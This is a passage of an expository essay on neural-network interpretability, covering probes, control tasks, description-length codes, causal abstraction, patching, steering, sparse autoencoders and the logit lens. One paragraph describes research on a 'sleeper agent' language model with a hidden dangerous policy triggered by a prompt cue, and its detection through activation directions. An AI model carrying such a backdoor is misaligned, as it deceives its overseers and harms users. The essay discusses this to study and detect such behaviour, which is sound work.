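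| Mollo and Millière | In the history of selection and in the environment | No, if training selected for information about different things |
| Bickhard | In the interactions that the system anticipates | Yes, but a classifier that anticipates nothing has no content |

No measurement of the networks could reveal a difference in content. The companies could swap the two files, and both products would work as before. If Dretske, Millikan, or Mollo and Millière are right, the network's own use of its states cannot supply the whole decoding rule, because both networks now use their states in the same way.

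Bickhard objects to such accounts for this reason. As Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya report his argument, a history external to the system cannot play a causal role inside it, and only an outside observer can know that history. Someone would already have to represent the state, the world and their past relationship, which reintroduces the homunculus. A defender of these accounts can reply that a heart has the function of pumping blood because of what hearts did in the past, whether or not anyone knows that past. The history also explains why the heart, or the network, has its present structure. This is a fair reply about what fixes the content, but the key is still external to the system.

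Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya share Bickhard's preference for an internal standard of error. They point out that a feed-forward classifier, in which signals travel only from input to output, might label a young face with painted wrinkles as old. By its own standard this is not a mistake, because it correctly detected wrinkles. They propose instead a small circuit with a unit for salt. The unit becomes active when the circuit registers something white, which creates an expectation that tasting it will produce a salty sensation. If tasting then produces no salty sensation, an error unit suppresses the salt unit.

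The circuit can correct itself in a way that the digit classifier can't. But its simplest version defines salt by two pairs, looking with white and tasting with salty. Swapping these pairs changes none of the connections, so someone who saw only the wiring could not tell which pair involved the tongue. More concepts might remove this symmetry, but the labels on the remaining units would still depend on what the circuit's sensors respond to.

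A system can report its own states correctly even if what they represent depends on its history. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that when a person thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", that thought contains the thought that water is wet. Whatever outside facts fix the content of one therefore fix the content of the other. Suppose both companies add an identical part to their networks that prints a mark whenever the fourth output is highest, and each company uses the mark as a word for what that output represents. The mark then means "seven" in the first network and "L" in the second, and both reports are correct. But neither network could determine which report it was making, because the two have the same weights, wiring and activations.

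## What a trained probe brings from outside the network

Researchers who want to know what a layer carries usually supply the missing key themselves, as a set of labelled examples. They use it to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a chosen property from the layer's activations. The most common kind is the linear probe, which works much like the last layer of the digit classifier:

1. Someone collects inputs and labels each one with the property of interest, for example by marking every word in a set of sentences as a noun, a verb and so on.
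2. The researcher runs the inputs through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activation h of one layer each time.
3. A training procedure adjusts a matrix W and a list of constants b until the predictions ŷ = g(Wh + b) match the labels as closely as possible. The function g turns scores into probabilities.
4. The researcher measures how often the probe is right on labelled examples that played no part in its training.

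Suppose an outsider has the middle-layer activations of the shopping network for many baskets, each labelled "more apples" or "more pears". She could train a probe on them and get the weights (1, −1), which give baskets with more apples a positive score. If she had the re-encoded layer instead, training could produce the weights (4, −3), which give each basket the same score as the first probe did. The labels let her find a suitable rule for either version.

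Swapped labels would go undetected, as with the labelled reference networks for digits, because a probe with weights (−1, 1) would match them just as well. The names of the two groups come from whoever labelled the baskets.

Labels can also fail to show which property a probe has found. Pohl and colleagues imagine studying ripeness with apples that tend to be ripe when red and unripe when green. A brain response to colour would then look like a response to ripeness. Ripe green apples would reveal the mistake, but an experimenter would include them only if she already suspected that the response was to colour.

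The labelled examples need not closely resemble the cases of interest. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a language model with a hidden dangerous policy that is switched on by a trigger in the prompt, such as a certain year. The researchers recorded activations for questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted one average activation from the other to get a direction, and an activation's position along that direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. None of the examples contained the trigger or the dangerous behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the activations for triggered and untriggered prompts lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, the "yes" and "no" answers may have provided little more than a way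 to decide which group to call dangerous.

### Why a successful probe proves little by itself

A network computes its activations from the input, so they can't hold more information about any property than the input does. This is the data-processing inequality of information theory. For any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Here X could be a sentence, t(X) the activation it produces, and Y the grammatical role of one of its words. If a layer preserves every difference between sentences, the two sides are equal for every property Y. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost certainly preserve every difference if they have random weights and calculate with unlimited precision. The activations of such a network therefore contain as much information about grammar as the sentence does,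 even though the network has learned nothing.

A probe of unlimited power could extract that information from any re-encoding of the layer by first undoing the re-encoding. Its accuracy would depend on the sentences and the labels, so it would not be evidence of what the network had learned.

Ordinary probes can come close to this. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context. A linear probe on the first of its two context layers chose the right part of speech from 45 options for 97.2 per cent of words. When Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's representations of single words but ran them through an untrained context network, the figure was still 96.3 per cent.

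### Attempts to put a price on the key

Hewitt and Liang proposed giving the same probe a second task that the network could not have learned. In this *control task*, every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Walk" might count as an adjective in every sentence. There is no rule to discover, so the probe has to memorise the words one by one. They then calculate

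selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its accuracy of 97.3 per cent is weak evidence about ELMo. It also often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the linear probe seldom did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected a plural ending and a proper name separately and combined them itself.

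Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because words are easier to identify from the first layer, which a probe can use as a shortcut.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels is due entirely to the probe. The paper's prompt-based method scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which uses such labels. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A control label depends only on the word, and the activations usually identify the word, so a high control score may partly reflect what the activations contain.

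Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) defends selectivity as a way to isolate the linguistic knowledge in a model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early steps work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two language models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

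Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, charge for the probe directly. In their set-up, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe p, the message would need

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

bits, where yᵢ is the label for activation hᵢ. A label that the probe considers 50 per cent likely costs one bit, and one that it considers 99 per cent likely costs about 0.015 bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the cost must include it.

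Voita and Titov calculate this cost in two ways. The variational code includes the probe's weights in the message, but only as precisely as the task requires:

L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ).

Here Alice and Bob agree beforehand on α, a probability distribution over possible weights θ, and training produces a second distribution, β. The term KL(β‖α) measures how much β differs from α and gives the code length for the probe. The other term is the average code length for the labels when the weights come from β.

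The online code sends no weights. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels uncompressed, and she and Bob each train the same probe on them. She uses that probe to compress the next batch, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With S batches, K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first batch, the length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in batch i + 1 | their activations),

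where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and θᵢ are the weights after training on the first i batches. The code is short if the probe can learn the property from a few examples.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, with 950,028 labelled words. Without compression, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits. Given the first layer's activations, the variational code took 85 kilobits for the real parts of speech and 470 for random ones, and the online code took 96 and 515. An ordinary probe's accuracies on the same activations were much closer, at 97.5 per cent for the real labels and 91.9 per cent for the random ones.

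These figures come close to measuring how large a key an outsider needs. Bob has the activations, and with another 85 kilobits he can sort all 950,028 words into the right categories. The categories would still only be numbered, and matching the 45 numbers to the 45 known parts of speech takes another log₂ 45!, or about 186 bits. The 85 kilobits exclude whatever Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, including the type of probe, the distribution α and the training procedure. An agreement designed to suit the data could make the code length look small for almost any probe, as the choice of computer can in Kolmogorov complexity.

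Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, include the reader's limits in the definition of information. Let V be the set of readers that someone is able or allowed to use, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about Y is the average cost of predicting it with the best reader in V:

H_V(Y|X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log f[x](y)],

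where f[x](y) is the probability that reader f gives to y after seeing x. The usable information is the amount by which X lowers this cost, compared with predicting Y without seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible reader, this is Shannon's mutual information.

For example, suppose two units are each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is whether they differ. The activation determines Y, so the mutual information is one bit. But no linear probe can give better probabilities on average than an even guess, so the information usable by linear probes is zero. Now re-encode the layer so that the second unit is 1 if the original two units differed and 0 otherwise. This change is reversible, so the mutual information is still one bit, but a linear probe can now read Y from the second unit, which raises the usable information from zero to one bit.

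Processing can therefore create usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for Shannon's kind. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version, which measures what a representation makes usable beyond some other variable. If that variable is the network's input, the measure credits the network only with what it has made easier to read. (Tests of whether models can report their own states need a similar comparison with the input.)

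Under the definition, the researcher chooses V. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes, control tasks and possibly description length, and they treat a probe's success as a hypothesis that needs causal testing. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) still uses description-length probes. Sutter and colleagues say the probing literature never settled how to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy.

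### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues show that the same difficulty affects causal abstraction, a method that tests whether a network implements a given algorithm by changing its activations. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they test records in a single internal variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name.

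A researcher looks for this variable in a network by training an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activation as a new list of the same length, with part of the list reserved for the variable. She tests the map by running the network on two sentences. She replaces the reserved part from one sentence with the reserved part from the other, converts the list back to an activation with φ⁻¹, and runs the rest of the network. The test succeeds if the network's output is the one the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

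Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Every layer preserves all differences between inputs.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
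- The network solves the task.

They consider these conditions reasonable but acknowledge that the second and third can fail. The proof works because an unrestricted map can identify the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and choose an activation that makes the remaining layers produce the right output. Since the map itself carries out the algorithm, the test provides no information about how the network solves the task.

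Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. With a powerful map, they matched the algorithm to Pythia language models of every size they tried, including two that never learned the task. The match was perfect even for models with random weights. With linear maps, the match improved roughly in line with the model's own performance, which seems more sensible. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the linear map may also learn part of the task.

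The powerful maps did badly on names that were not in their training data, which suggests that they had memorised answers for familiar names. Sutter and colleagues conclude that tests on new kinds of input should have a central role. These tests do not require knowing in advance how the network encodes information, but a researcher must still decide what counts as a new kind of input.

Using a linear probe assumes that the network encodes the property linearly, and the probe will miss information encoded in other ways. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that non-linear probes recover sentence structure better than linear ones. They advise choosing between the two case by case, and admit that they cannot formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps. A more modest defence of linear probes is that they fail on many arbitrary labellings, so a probe's success is some evidence about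 the activations. In many networks, the next layer also begins by taking weighted sums, so the network could easily use whatever a linear probe can read.

### Testing whether the network uses the information

A layer can contain information that the rest of the network ignores, so researchers also change the activation and watch the output. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues credit to Elazar and colleagues (2021), they remove the information that a probe has found. If w is the probe's direction, the altered activation is

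h̃ = h − (h · w / |w|²) w.

In the shopping network, three apples and one pear give h = (3, 1), and the probe for "more apples" has w = (1, −1). The formula gives h̃ = (2, 2), so the probe can no longer detect that apples outnumber pears. The difference output falls from 2 to 0, which correctly shows that the network was using this information. But the price also falls, from seven euros to six, because the formula changed both counts. Someone who looked only at the price might wrongly conclude that the network calculates it by comparing apples with pears.

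An unchanged output can also be misleading, because removing one copy of the information may have no effect if the network holds another copy elsewhere. Removing a single direction can leave traces that another probe could find, so researchers often train a new probe and repeat the removal several times.

Activation patching tests whether the information the probe finds is enough to change the output. A researcher runs the network on one input that has the property and one that lacks it. She copies the activation's component along the probe's direction from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output shifts towards the property. She must choose a layer and a position in the text, and a poor choice can hide a real effect.

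Patching can also create an effect that the network never produces on its own. Suppose unit A is 2 when a property is present and 0 when it is absent, but the next layer depends only on unit B, which is 0 for every ordinary input. The property therefore doesn't affect the output. If the researcher patches along the direction (1, 1), the activation (2, 0) has the component (1, 1) along this direction, so copying it into (0, 0) gives (1, 1). Unit B is now active, so the output changes and the network appears to use the property.

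Makelov and colleagues (2024) called such cases interpretability illusions. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that they depend on how causality is defined. The dispute matters for any direction found by training, because training may select a direction for its effect on the output even when the network doesn't normally use it.

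In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activation instead of copying its value from another run. The direction can be a probe's weights or the difference between the average activations for two kinds of prompt. A direction calculated from prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers can strongly change how often it refuses. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction may work for one model or kind of text but fail for another, and that it can affect several features at once.

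Steering can sometimes expose a wrong label. If someone had swapped the labels "refuse" and "comply" in the examples, adding the supposed refusal direction would make the model more willing to answer, and anyone reading its replies could notice. But this check works only because the researcher already understands the language of the replies.

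## What sparse dictionaries bring from outside the network

Unlike a probe, which can find only the properties that someone has prepared labels for, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of directions, its dictionary, using only a few of them for each activation. Researchers hope that each direction will be a *feature*, meaning that it corresponds to one concept.

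The hope rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents more features than it has units. Each feature has its own direction instead of its own unit, and only a few features are active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each f is a feature's direction, m is much larger than the number of units, and most of the strengths a are zero. An SAE has to recover the directions and the strengths from the activations alone.

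### A dictionary for fruit

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, and the decoder adds up the dictionary's directions in those strengths:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the directions, and σ is a function that sets many of the strengths to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

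L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active entries, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

The middle layer of the shopping network gives the number of apples and pears in a basket. Suppose the shop also sells a ready-made bag of three apples and four pears, and the dictionary has three directions of length one: (1, 0) for apples, (0, 1) for pears and (0.6, 0.8) for the bag. The decoder can rebuild the basket (3, 4) perfectly in two ways:

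- 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ
- 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ

If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the bag. A TopK SAE with k = 1 can reach the same result by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction and keeping only the largest score. The scores are 3, 4 and 5, and the 5 alone rebuilds the basket exactly.

The dictionary depends on information from outside the network, even though nobody labelled a basket. It includes the bag because customers bought it, although the next layer has no weights for bags and calculates the price from apples and pears. If the training baskets had come from a shop without ready-made bags, there would have been no reason to include the bag as a third direction, and a dictionary with two entries would have had no room for it.

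The preference for few active entries is also an assumption, and it can hide simpler features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might contain those six features and use two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries can represent every coloured shape with one active entry, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations. In some domains, useful concepts may not be rare. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give the example of a knight fork in chess.

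SAEs are also built on the assumption that concepts correspond to straight directions. Leask and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a circle. A dictionary can only approximate a circle with several directions, and there may be many equally good ways to choose them.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much the training data matter by generating activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions occurred thousands of times as often as others, much as some concepts do in real text. Four kinds of SAE each captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. A dictionary trained on legal documents would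 therefore probably miss concepts that are common only in poetry, even if the network represents them.

### When the activations determine the dictionary

Without a sparsity condition, the activations could not determine the directions. Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds x as Dz, where D is its dictionary and z holds the strengths. For any rotation R, the dictionary DR⁻¹ with the strengths Rz rebuilds x equally well, because the two changes cancel, as they did when the engineer re-encoded the shopping network. If she turns the directions for apples and pears by 45 degrees, the strengths for a basket of three apples change from (3, 0) to (2.12, −2.12), but the decoder still rebuilds the basket perfectly.

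Sparsity breaks this tie if many baskets contain only one kind of fruit, because the original directions then need one active entry to describe each of those baskets, while the rotated ones need two. If the baskets had no favoured directions, sparsity wouldn't help, just as letter frequencies don't help a codebreaker when all sequences of letters are equally likely.

Reordering a dictionary's entries, or doubling a direction's length and halving its strengths, never changes how well the dictionary fits the data. Mathematicians therefore call a dictionary *identifiable* if the data determine it up to order and scale.

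When the dictionary is known, the classical condition for recovering the strengths uses its *spark*, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a combination of the others. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that a description with at most m active entries is unique if the spark is greater than 2m. The dictionary for fruit has a spark of 3, because any two of its directions are independent but the bag is a combination of apples and pears. Descriptions with one active entry are therefore unique, since 3 is greater than 2, but descriptions with two active entries are not. For example, the basket (3, 4) had two such descriptions.

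If the dictionary is unknown, the data must satisfy further conditions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem about two dictionaries that both satisfy the spark condition. If both rebuild a suitable set of examples perfectly with k active entries, they must be the same up to order and scale. For a dictionary with d entries, the set contains

n = k × C(d, k)²

examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries. With 40 active entries out of 4,096, n has about 195 digits, so no real corpus could provide the full set.

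Far fewer examples can be enough in practice. Song and colleagues generated data from 16 known features, with three active at a time. The formula gives 940,800 examples for this case, but with 50,000 a TopK SAE learned directions whose average similarity to the true ones was 0.97. A standard SAE, which uses the penalty, reached 0.63. Other proofs relax or change the assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers cases where the number of features is not known in advance, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery as sparsity becomes so extreme that two features are almost never active at once.

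*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that even a perfectly stable dictionary may not be enough. It proves that some dictionaries allow two equally accurate encoders to activate different entries for the same input, as with the bag and the loose fruit. It also proves that two SAEs will nearly agree on both the directions and the strengths if they rebuild the activations accurately, if directions that are active together are distinct enough, and if the data contain enough different combinations of features. The last condition would fail, for example, if every customer bought apples and pears in the same proportion, because the baskets would then give no way to separate the two.

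### Naming the entries

Training an SAE yields a numbered list of directions. Even if the list were perfectly reproducible, matching 4,096 entries to 4,096 given names would take log₂ 4,096!, or about 43,000 bits of information. Researchers get this information from the texts that activate each entry:

1. They run a large collection of text through the network and record where each entry is active.
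2. A person or a language model reads the passages that activate an entry most strongly and describes what they have in common.
3. A language model receives this description and new passages, and predicts which ones activate the entry. The accuracy of its predictions is the description's score.

The texts and the reader's knowledge of English are a second key, separate from the assumptions used to find the directions. Someone who had only the recorded activations could train the same dictionary but would have no passages to name its entries from. Researchers can then use the names to train a language model to describe activations.

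*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an example where naming works well. A language model described an entry in one SAE as adverbs that express frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes". It gave almost the same description to the matching entry in a second SAE, and the two descriptions scored 0.94 and 0.99 out of 1.

The score measures how well a description predicts activity in a collection of text. It doesn't test whether the network uses the direction, or whether another description would predict the same activity. In the earlier example of apples that are ripe when red and unripe when green, "red" and "ripe" would get the same score.

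### Different seeds, different features

If the directions belong to the network, training a second SAE on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. The two SAEs differed only in the seed, which sets their random starting weights.

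Because the entries have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose matched the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize their average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if the encoder's weights and the decoder's weights gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both. In the first comparison, 42 per cent of entries met both conditions. The figure was 30 per cent for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries.

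Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of entries without counterparts. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's entries still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Language-model descriptions of many of these entries scored poorly, but others scored well, including a score of 0.865 for an entry that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses entries that a person would find meaningful.

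The amount of overlap also depended on the researchers' choices. It fell when dictionaries had more entries or more active entries, and rose with longer training. Overlap was higher among SAEs with a sparsity penalty than among TopK SAEs, the opposite of what Song and colleagues' synthetic test would suggest.

Song and colleagues reply that suitable design and training can make dictionaries much more consistent. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched entries of TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations, and find that more consistent dictionaries also received more similar descriptions. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's result, because an average of 0.80 can include many entries below their threshold of 0.7.

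Nelson and colleagues found that SAEs can learn similar directions on average but still differ considerably in which entries are active. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 40 of 4,096 entries active at a time. Matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active entries overlapped by only 0.40, measured as the number of entries in both sets divided by the number in either. This corresponds to sharing about 23 of the 40 active entries. Allowing negative strengths raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 shared entries.

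Nelson and colleagues also tried a more powerful encoder, which refined its choice of entries over several steps. The overlap reached 0.997 in the simpler of two tests on synthetic data, but only 0.38 on Pythia-160M, even though this encoder rebuilt the model's activations more accurately than any other version. They suspect that the training procedure causes the remaining difficulty. Another possibility is that real activations, unlike the synthetic data, are not sums of a few fixed directions.

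*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) confirms that feature stability across seeds depends heavily on sparsity. After training on a billion tokens, about 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active entries, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. Statistics from a single run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87 per cent of the time, so a researcher could use them to set aside doubtful features without training many SAEs.

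Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer an explanation that makes the instability less damaging. They found that unstable features lie together in low-dimensional regions, which reappear from seed to seed even though the individual directions don't. The problem of rotations returns within these regions, since two SAEs can learn the same plane but different directions in it. On this account, the activations determine the region, while the random starting weights help determine the directions.

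### Larger dictionaries find other features

The size of the dictionary changes its contents even more directly. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 entries each, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. In the SAE with 1,536 entries, 657 had no close match in the smallest SAE. Adding one of these entries to the smallest SAE usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had missed information in the activations.

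Other entries in the larger dictionaries were narrower versions of entries in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues describe an earlier finding about base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One entry for base64 in a small SAE became three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded text.

To test whether entries could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in another SAE's dictionary. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. The second SAE captured only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so these breakdowns leave out a lot. Given only the descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the entry's own description from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

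Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They are unsure whether a network has such basic features at all. Their advice is sensible for someone who wants a useful description, but it makes the dictionary's size part of the decoding key. The researcher's choice of size then partly determines whether the network "has" a feature for Einstein or only features for scientists, Germany and fame.

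### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues asked whether an SAE would find nameable features in a network without learned knowledge. They randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in several ways, such as replacing all the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, or using the weights the models had before training. They trained SAEs on the randomised models and on the trained originals. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 entries from each SAE and tested the descriptions on further text.

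In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the randomised models as for the trained ones. The gap was wider for small models than for large ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random input for every occurrence of a token, and the scores fell close to chance.

The control suggests that the nameable features may come from the text itself. Ordinary text is sparse, since any particular word or topic appears only occasionally. A random matrix turns a sum of a few directions into another sum of a few directions, so random layers can preserve this sparsity. An SAE could then find features in the activations that reflect the text, even if the network has learned nothing.

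Heap and colleagues' examples also show how much a description can add. In one randomised model, an entry responded to the string "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model added the idea of authority when it described the entry as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as it would if entries there responded to more abstract topics. In randomised models, entries mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Learned features therefore do affect the entries, but the usual score doesn't detect this. In earlier work on single-layer models, the score did distinguish trained models from random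 ones.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while fixing either the encoder's weights or the dictionary's directions at their random starting values. In a third version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72.

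The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting value. In a layer with 2,304 units, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any given feature, so training could still move the directions a long way towards real features. Even so, the comparison shows that a good score is weak evidence that training found the right directions.

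These results also limit what the work on identifiability can establish. If two SAEs agree perfectly, the data have determined the dictionary, but the data are the network's responses to a chosen corpus. A randomised network could also produce a fully reproducible dictionary. To show that a feature is part of the network's own processing, researchers need to compare the network with a randomly weighted one and test whether later layers use the feature.

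### Building the dictionary in, or reading it from the weights

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman tried to avoid a separate dictionary in *Codebook Features* (2023). They retrained transformers so that each layer's activations had to pass through a codebook, a learned list of vectors called codes. Later layers receive the sum of the few codes most similar to an activation instead of the activation itself. The retrained language models, with up to 410 million parameters, performed only modestly worse. Activating the codes associated with a topic could steer a model's text towards that topic.

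Later layers receive only the codes, so the codes are part of the network's processing, which an SAE's entries may not be. But the retrained network differs from the original, and researchers still choose the size of the codebook and the number of active codes, and name the codes by reading the texts that activate them.

A method that needs neither a corpus nor a second network would come closer to reading the network without outside help. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for patterns in whether weights are positive, negative or zero. They studied small networks that compute Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false inputs using operations such as "and" and "or".

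In their introductory example, the network has to detect when inputs 3 and 6 are both 1. Both inputs have a weight of 1 into units 4 and 10 and a weight of 0 into all the other units. Each of the two units computes

max(0, x₃ + x₆ − 1),

which is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A reader who finds the same pattern of weights for inputs 3 and 6 can infer that the network combines them, without ever running it. Other pairs of inputs use other sets of units, which may overlap a little, so a single unit can take part in several unrelated calculations.

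The example network was designed by hand, but Adler and colleagues found similar patterns in networks trained in the ordinary way. They extracted the whole calculation from the weights of some of these networks. Most had only one middle layer, and the work on deeper networks is preliminary. It is uncertain whether the method would work on a language model, where the inputs are words and few of the calculations may resemble short formulas.

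The weights also don't determine what the inputs represent, as with the digit classifier. Even describing the units in the example as computing "and" depends on the convention that 1 means "true". If 1 means "false" throughout, the same weights compute "or", because the result is "false" only when both inputs are false.

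## Reading activations with the network's own output layer and processing

The last layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, like every other layer. The model turns this list into text by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, a fixed set of weights that gives each token in the vocabulary a score. The matrix is therefore a decoding rule that the network itself uses. Researchers can also apply it to earlier activations and get words without labelling examples for a probe or naming the entries of a dictionary.

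### The logit lens

In a transformer, each layer reads a running vector called the residual stream and adds something to it. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes this vector after some layer ℓ and skips all the layers that remain:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)).

Here h_ℓ is the activation, norm rescales it to a standard size, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a tiny model has a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of three words, with these rows in W_U:

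- spider: (1, 0)
- ant: (0, 1)
- snail: (−1, −1)

Without the rescaling, the activation (2, 1) gives "spider" a score of 2, "ant" a score of 1 and "snail" a score of −3. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of about 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent.

The lens works only if the earlier layer encodes its information the same way as the last one. Suppose the tiny model's middle layer stores the two numbers in the opposite order, and a later layer swaps them back. The middle activation is then (1, 2), and the logit lens ranks "ant" first, although the model eventually outputs "spider". Someone who saw only the lens's output couldn't tell that it was wrong.

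Real models are less prone to this because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, but how they encode information still changes from layer to layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the logit lens is biased towards some tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

### A learned translation for each layer

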